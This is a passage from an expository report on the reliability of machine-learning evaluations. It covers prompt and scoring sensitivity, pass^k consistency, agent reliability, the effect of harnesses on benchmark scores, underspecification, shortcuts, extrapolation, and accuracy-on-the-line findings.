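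The paper attributes the difference to the numbers, but the order changed too. The version GPT-4 failed mentions the sisters first and the one it solved mentions the brothers first, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Either way, a benchmark with only one version of this problem could have recorded GPT-4 as nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Taking the most common answer from many runs would not have helped, because that answer was wrong on the versions with low scores.

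These results come from older models. Nezhurina and colleagues also report strong fluctuations on related problems for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, early reasoning models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

### How much remains when the scoring is fixed

A strict scoring program can make a stable model look unstable. If the expected answer is "B" and the model writes the full text of option B, the program may mark it wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without using a written answer. These probabilities may depend on the format even if the answer the model would write does not. Sclar and colleagues used this method for their main results.

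In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the scoring method affects variation across prompts. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method and 0.5 points with the language model as judge. Using the judge also made the rankings of the four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

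A carefully written scoring program can give results about as stable as the judge's. Hua and colleagues found this on a benchmark of mathematics problems, using a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as different forms of the same fraction.

One paper concludes that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. This is well supported for average accuracy, but the paper's data show that individual answers still changed with the prompt. For each benchmark, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions. The table gives the share of questions that the model got either right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12.

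| Benchmark | Model | Same result in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
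| All six | – | 73% |

On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while this happens, because a template that causes some errors may prevent others. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved, yet its result changed on 14% of the questions that people checked. A stable average is enough for comparing models, but someone who asks one question in one wording depends on that particular answer.

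### Irrelevant details and newer models

Researchers can also overestimate instability by treating two tasks as equivalent when they aren't. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave each problem an extra detail that they considered irrelevant. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on problems with such details.

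*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their modified problems, so the new study used similar ones written by Opus 4.6. Accuracy on these fell much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked 945 of the problems and classified the added detail as truly irrelevant in only 117. On those 117, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

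This is good evidence that the models respond to what the added detail says, not just to its presence. GPT-4o improved as much as the newer models did, so the questions probably caused much of the original drop. But the filter may have removed too many problems. For example, it removed one that mentions last month's price, which a careful person would probably ignore. Since a language model chose which problems to keep, it may have removed the ones that confuse language models. When a different model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

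### Consistency over repeated runs

A company that uses a model for the same task every day needs to know whether it will succeed every time. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If a system succeeds on task t with probability pₜ and its attempts are independent, then

pass^k = the average of pₜ^k over all tasks

Two systems with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 values. If system A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding eight times in a row, is 0.8^8, or 17%. System B always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest, so its average is also 80%, but its pass^8 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6^8, or 51%. System C always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always fails on the others, so its pass^8 is 80%.

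| System | Average success | All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | At least 1 of 8 succeeds (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8 on every task | 80% | 17% | over 99.99% |
| B: 1.0 on half, 0.6 on half | 80% | 51% | 99.97% |
| C: 1.0 on 80%, 0 on 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last column shows a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can easily check the answers and keep a correct one, such as finding a proof. System A is the best by pass@k but the worst by pass^8. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the success rate is the same on every task. A company that knows only the 80% average can therefore be sure only that pass^8 is between 17% and 80%.

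B and C have an advantage only when the same task is repeated. If a customer gives a system eight different tasks, each drawn at random from the whole set, the chance that it succeeds at all eight is 0.8^8, or 17%, for all three systems.

Testers can estimate pass^k from repeated runs by calculating the fraction of groups of k runs in which every run succeeds. If a system succeeds in 4 of 5 runs on a task, both runs succeed in 6 of the 10 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Squaring the measured 80% success rate would give 64%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. Estimating pass^8 without further assumptions takes at least eight runs per task.

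### The reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

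They ran each task five times in its original form. They also tested each model with five paraphrases of every task, with simulated tool failures, and with changes to the format of the data that the tools return. Their measure of consistency is

the average of (2pₜ − 1)² over all tasks

where pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time counts as 0. System A above would score 0.36, B 0.52 and C 1.

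Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well the agents' stated confidence predicted their success, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

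Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well. Paraphrasing the instructions affected some models much more than others, and the newest models generally did only modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues measured this effect by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, with the result capped at 1. A paraphrase that broke three tasks and fixed three others would count as having no effect, so individual tasks may be more sensitive to wording than this measure suggests.

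The agents' confidence did become better calibrated. When they reported 80% confidence on tasks, for example, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results are a strong reason not to infer consistency from a high average score, but they don't show that consistency will stay low as accuracy improves. If the average success rate is a, the consistency measure is at least (2a − 1)², so an agent that succeeds 95% of the time must score at least 0.81. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of the variation in those models may come from random sampling.

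### One model under two harnesses

The software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test, called a harness, can affect the model's score more than any of the wording changes in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, are an unusually clear example. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

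OpenAI first described the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol normally reasons privately before each action and keeps that reasoning for later. The benchmark's official harness discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. The model could still see brief notes and a record of its moves, but the harness deleted the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI set the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

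ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next flagship model under both conditions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). Under its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and compresses long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting. On the same games, the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

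| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. The difference between harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other. Interpolation between effort settings can also fail. Someone who had tested Astra under the Standard harness with no reasoning and with medium effort might have expected about 37% at low effort, but it scored 17.5%.

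The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% each depend on the harness as well as the model. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer whose software keeps the model's reasoning, and the Standard score to one whose software keeps only the model's notes. A customer who builds a different harness would have to test the model in it.

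Confusing the two conditions can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, reports that many people, including TNW in its earlier coverage, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, under which Astra's best score was 62.7%.

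## Why can systems with equal test scores behave differently in new conditions?

Two models can get the same score on the same test, run with the same harness, and still behave very differently in conditions the test left out. Training data largely determine how a well-fitted model behaves on cases similar to those in the data, but they are compatible with many different behaviours on other cases.

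### Two controllers with the same record

Suppose the drone company has two versions of its landing controller and has tested both in winds of 0, 5 and 10 metres per second. At wind speed w, version A lands this many centimetres from the centre of the pad:

A(w) = 5 + w

Version B lands at a distance of

B(w) = 5 + w + 0.02·w(w − 5)(w − 10)

The extra term equals 0 at all three tested speeds, so the two versions have identical test results.

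| Wind speed | Tested? | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | yes | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 5 m/s | yes | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 7 m/s | no | 12 cm | 11.2 cm |
| 10 m/s | yes | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| 15 m/s | no | 20 cm | 35 cm |
| 20 m/s | no | 25 cm | 85 cm |

Between 0 and 10 m/s the versions never differ by more than a centimetre, but at 20 m/s they are 60 centimetres apart. A fourth test at 7 m/s would expose this B, but multiplying the extra term by (w − 7) gives another function that passes all four tests and is wrong at 15 m/s. The same method works for any finite number of tests. If the company knew that the distance grows linearly, two tests would rule out every such function, but it would have to learn that from something other than the tests.

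D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a patient is infectious. Early in the epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

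β − 1/D

per day. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference but not β or D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2. With β = 1.2 and D = 1, it is also 0.2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But in the first version about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second only about 1.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. More early case counts would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Epidemiologists address this by using other kinds of evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

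### Models that differ only in their random seed

A neural network may have millions of parameters, so the data leave far more undetermined. To see the effect, researchers can train the same network several times and change only the random seed, a number the software uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 this way, along with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

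| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
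| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

If the copies' scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Chance can't explain much of the 11-point gap, because on 50,000 images it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones.

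The effect was much smaller for brightness and for ObjectNet, but even there, models with equal average accuracy gave different answers on individual images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in medicine. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on this camera than on the standard test, but the comparison rests on only 287 images. The researchers also found the problem in simple models when they built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using different variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. The models did about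 equally well on held-out British data, but their results varied much more on people outside that population.

The widest differences come from a language task. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) took 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and trained each one further on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

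McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set for checking whether a model relies on crude rules. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. Under this rule, "the pilot called the engineer" would imply "the engineer called the pilot". The table covers pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
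|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase with a preposition | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence read as active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A plausible reason is that sentence pairs that break the rule are uncommon in MNLI, so a copy that relies on the rule loses few points on MNLI. Training then only weakly favors a model that has learned to tell subjects from objects, and small random differences during training can decide which kind of model results. But no copy handled the passive sentences, so a different seed would probably not have fixed that failure.

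Later work suggests that the copies fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins (regions of low training error). Gradually changing the weights of a copy from one group into those of a copy from the other would therefore produce worse models along the way.

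Some variation between seeds is only noise from a small test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT on another language task. Error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rates was only 0.21 points. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation was real. Noise can't explain the HANS results either. For a model with a true accuracy of 19%, testing on only 100 swapped sentence pairs would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points, but McCoy and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 17 points.

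### Shortcuts in the data

A test can favour the wrong model however often developers retrain. This happens when the data contain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not everywhere the system will be used. D'Amour and colleagues recount a case, documented by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on ink that doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was a good predictor because it recorded a doctor's opinion, but a network meant to help form that opinion will normally be used before anyone has marked the skin.

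Suppose that doctors at one hospital draw ink marks on 90% of cancerous lesions and 10% of harmless ones. A network that calls a lesion cancerous only when it sees ink will be right 90% of the time on held-out photographs from that hospital. At a second hospital, where photographs are taken before any marking, it will call every lesion harmless and miss every cancer. Testing it on more photographs from the first hospital would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not reveal this failure.

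Shortcuts of this kind differ from underspecification because avoiding them can lower the test score. The doctor who drew the ink may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, such as how fast the lesion had grown. A network that ignores the ink would then score lower on the first hospital's test than one that uses it, so developers who pick the highest-scoring network will pick one that uses the ink. In an underspecified problem, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

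Training several copies helps distinguish the two situations. If the shortcut improves the fit to the training data, all the copies should rely on it. If they can fit the data equally well without it, some may rely on it much more than others. D'Amour and colleagues found the second pattern in 100 copies of BERT trained to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how much closer each copy rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, although all of them were about equally good at the task.

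### What networks compute far from their data

A network gives an output for any input, even one far outside its training data, and the network's structure partly determines that output. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this in ReLU networks. The output of a ReLU network consists of a limited number of straight-line pieces. If the input starts at the origin, where all the inputs are 0, and moves outwards in a fixed direction, it eventually enters the last piece on its path, and from then on the output follows a straight line.

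That argument doesn't say how far out the straight line begins. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a network f with one hidden layer,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β·h as t grows

where h is any further step in the same direction and β is a slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of its final value once t is of the order of 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and idealised training. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

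This makes some failures predictable. Suppose a network learns the force of the wind on the drone from wind speeds of 0 to 10 m/s, and that in suitable units the force is the square of the wind speed. The network may have almost no error within that range. At 10 m/s the force is 100 and is rising by 20 for each extra metre per second. If the network continues along that slope, it will predict 200 at 15 m/s, where the true value is 225, and 500 at 30 m/s, where the true value is 900.

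Developers can reduce this problem by choosing a better input. If they give the network w² instead of w, the force becomes a linear function of the input, and a network that continues in a straight line will be right. Xu and colleagues used this idea to explain why some networks that work on graphs can find shortest routes through much larger graphs than those in training. Finding a shortest route requires adding distances and taking the smallest sum. If the designers build "take the smallest" into the network, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. This approach requires knowledge of the problem. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* also found that networks with other units, such as tanh, have different limitations.

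Even when the target is linear, extrapolation depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training examples and they extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training or allowed only one sign for some inputs, the errors outside the data were much larger. For example, if every training landing had a payload of 1 kg, the data would contain no information about the effect of payload, so the network's slope in that direction could be anything.

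Knowing the general form of the output also doesn't determine its value. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained a network 1,000 times on noisy values of a rising wave for inputs between 20 and 40. Every run fitted this range well. Over the wider range from 0 to 50, the typical error varied from about 29 in the best run to 185 in the worst. Kutz and colleagues point out that reporting only the best run would give a very misleading picture of the method.

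For images and text, by contrast, networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed this on eight data sets, with several kinds of network, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant was often close to the best prediction a model could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. For a model that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average of the training values.

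Their explanation is that training adjusts each layer's weights to respond to the patterns that the training data produce. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds. In the trained networks, these constants together gave roughly the best prediction possible without using the input.

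The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling every input doubles the output, so scaling up the inputs can make the output grow without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly studied inputs that change in kind rather than overall size, such as photographs with added noise, and their theory explicitly limits how large the inputs can be. A wind stronger than any in training is more like a change in size, while an unfamiliar landing pad in a camera image is more like a change in kind.

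The drift toward a constant prediction can be useful if the constant is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers that could decline to answer. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining earned 0. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so a model that has drifted to the constant prediction will decline. Models trained to predict these rewards did decline more often as the images became stranger, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. But an average motor command from landings in light winds is not a cautious choice in a gale. The drift also has exceptions, including adversarial examples, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when to rely on it.

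In *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), language models fine-tuned to predict numbers tended to output values they had seen in training when given inputs outside their training range.

### Written reasoning outside the training distribution

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. If a model has learned a general method, these steps should also help it with unfamiliar problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial tasks, because outsiders don't know exactly what commercial models were trained on.

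Their tasks apply two operations to short strings of letters. "Substitute" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The researchers trained models from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested them on others.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct intermediate steps | Correct final answers |
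|---|---|---|---|
| All except rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except substitute–substitute | substitute–substitute | 100% | 0.01% |
| One mixed order only | the other mixed order | 0% | 100% |

The models were right every time on pairs that had appeared in training. In the training set for the first row, rotations were only ever followed by substitutions. A model that learned "after rotating, substitute" would make no errors on the familiar pairs but would fail on rotate–rotate after completing the first step correctly, which matches the results. In the last row, the models got the right answer using the wrong steps. Substituting and then rotating gives the same string as rotating and then substituting, so a model that followed its familiar order still produced the correct string. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that it had generalised perfectly.

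Models trained only on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, where they tended to add or remove letters to return to four. However, the models quickly learned the new operations they had failed on when unseen cases made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Sean Goedecke objects on his website that the model in these experiments is too small and that the task doesn't involve reasoning. He argues that applying a fixed operation to a string is computation rather than reasoning, which requires choosing between options. Real reasoning models often write "wait" and try another approach, but the toy task gives a model no opportunity to do that.

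The objection about size is weaker against the paper's current version, in which models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of two existing models with 8 and 14 billion all showed similar trends. Goedecke's point about the task is stronger, and the range of the training data matters too. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to make a model learn them as separate steps that can be combined freely, while a large commercial model is trained on many procedures combined in many ways. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real language is richer than their tasks and that they can't measure how far a given question lies from a commercial model's training data. Their experiments are good evidence that fluent steps and perfect scores on familiar problems don't establish a general method, but much weaker evidence about how often today's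 largest models fail for this reason.

### Systems that carry themselves out of the tested range

A system that acts can also create new conditions itself, because each action affects its next input. Suppose the drone's controller learned by imitating an expert pilot, and the developers test it by comparing its commands with the pilot's at each moment in recordings of the pilot's other landings. If the controller makes a small mistake, the next moment of the recording still shows the drone where the pilot flew it. In a real landing, the mistake would put the drone slightly off course, perhaps tilted at an angle the pilot never let it reach. The controller has no training data for that situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

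Ross and Bagnell showed how quickly this can add up. Suppose a landing takes T decisions, and the controller makes a mistake with probability at most ε at each one, as long as it has made none before. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the drone somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at decision 1 spoils all T decisions, one at decision 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is then at most

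ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which grows in proportion to T²ε. With 100 decisions and a mistake rate of 0.1%, this comes to about 5 wrong decisions per landing. If every mistake affected only one decision, the figure would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the landing would double the smaller figure but roughly quadruple the larger one.

Actual systems often do better than this worst case. If the controller always returns to familiar conditions within k decisions, the expected number of wrong decisions is at most about kTε, which grows only in proportion to T. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than the error rate measured on the recordings. The same reasoning applies to a language model that writes a long chain of thought, since every word it writes becomes part of its next input. A model that detects an error and switches approach, as Goedecke describes, can keep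 one wrong step from causing more errors.

Simulations of molecules face a similar problem. A learned force field is a model that predicts the forces on atoms from their positions. The simulation uses these forces to move the atoms a tiny distance, then repeats the process from the new positions. With steps of one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), simulating a billionth of a second takes a million predictions. A slight error can push two atoms closer together than in any training example, and the next prediction may then be much worse. Fu and colleagues reported in 2022 that learned force fields with low errors on held-out data can still produce unstable simulations. Held-out error measures the accuracy of single predictions at positions chosen in advance, not how errors build up over a long run in which each prediction affects the next positions.

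### Which of these problems more testing can solve

Adding test cases from the same source makes the score more precise but doesn't reveal any of these problems. If a shortcut improves accuracy on those cases, a model that relies on it even scores higher than a better model that doesn't. Tests under different conditions can help, but how much depends on the cause.

| Cause | What tests under new conditions can do | What they leave unsolved |
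|---|---|---|
| The data permit many models | Show which copies work in the conditions tested, so that developers can choose one | The copies may still differ in other conditions |
| The data reward a shortcut | Reveal the failure, if the cue is missing or misleading in the new cases | Retraining on the same data will probably bring the shortcut back |
| The network's form doesn't match the target outside the data | Show how large the error is at the points tested | The same problem beyond the furthest test |
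| The system's actions lead to unfamiliar conditions | Measure the total effect, if the system acts for itself during complete runs | Longer runs, or runs from different starting points |

Developers can also use the new cases for training. Photographs of unmarked skin would make the ink less useful as a cue, and recordings of recoveries from bad angles would train the drone's controller to recover from them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a tiny share of new examples was enough. Developers would then need fresh cases to test the retrained system.

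Choosing among copies takes less work than collecting new training data, but a good result in one new condition may be a poor guide to performance in another. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations across the 50 copies of ResNet-50 between accuracy on one kind of corruption and accuracy on another. A developer who picked the copy that was most accurate on pixelated images would have had little reason to expect it to perform well on images with motion blur.

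## How well have test results predicted performance in new conditions?

When researchers trained the same network 50 times, each with a different random seed, the copies' scores on ordinary photographs poorly predicted their scores on corrupted ones. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so those scores gave little basis for ranking them. Test scores have predicted performance in new conditions much better when researchers compared models of very different quality and changed the conditions only a little.

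### A new test set made the old way

The mildest change is a new test set from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. Each worker saw 48 candidates for one label, with the original instructions, and at least ten workers judged each image. The final test set contained 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as they selected images from the old one.

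Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues estimate that the ImageNet loss equals about five years of progress.

| Model | Original ImageNet test | New ImageNet test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
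| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about 2 points either way. Another suspect is the heavy reuse of the old test sets, which can make scores too optimistic. If years of tuning had fitted the models to those particular images, the newest models should have gained little on the new ones. In fact they gained slightly more. On ImageNet, the results follow

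new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

so each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it came with about 1.7. Reuse might still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but it had not made the apparent progress illusory.

Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To check how much the selection of images matters, they made two more test sets from the same candidates, using images that the workers had selected more often.

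| Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change from the original accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three new test sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, and most testers would describe them in the same words, but average accuracy is about 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. How often workers selected the images doesn't fully explain the original drop, since they selected the old test images only 71% of the time, slightly less often than those in the hardest new set. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people labelled the images. In a preliminary check on CIFAR-10, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the old and new images, so the new ones seem to have been harder only for the models.

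### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same straight-line pattern under a wider range of changes. In experiments with more than 3,000 models, they trained each model on one data set, then tested it on held-out cases from that data set and on cases from different conditions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores under the different conditions that a straight line through the results accounts for.

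| Original data | New conditions | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another test set built to match it | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
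| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same lines as modern neural networks. Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer or on more data moved it along the line. Recht and colleagues had also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, and it fell almost exactly on their line, so its resistance to tiny deliberate changes gave it no extra protection against a new test set.

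Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they don't claim it is the true explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is the same as saying that the classifier is right whenever τ plus a random disturbance, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum of difficulty and disturbance has mean μ and standard deviation √(σ² + 1). The classifier's accuracy is therefore

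Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to this accuracy gives a linear function of s. The same is true for any other test set with its own μ and σ, so the transformed accuracies on two test sets are also linearly related. Miller and colleagues used this transformation, and it improved their linear fits.

Suppose σ is 1 on both test sets, and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy falls from 76% to 64% for a classifier with skill 1, and from 92% to 86% for one with skill 2. The better classifier still ranks first and loses fewer points, as in the ImageNet results.

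A developer can use such a line to predict a model's accuracy in the new conditions before testing it there. For example, an image classifier that scores 80% on the original ImageNet test should score about 68.6% on the new one. But someone must first test other models in the new conditions to find the line, because the original score alone isn't enough to predict the size of the drop.

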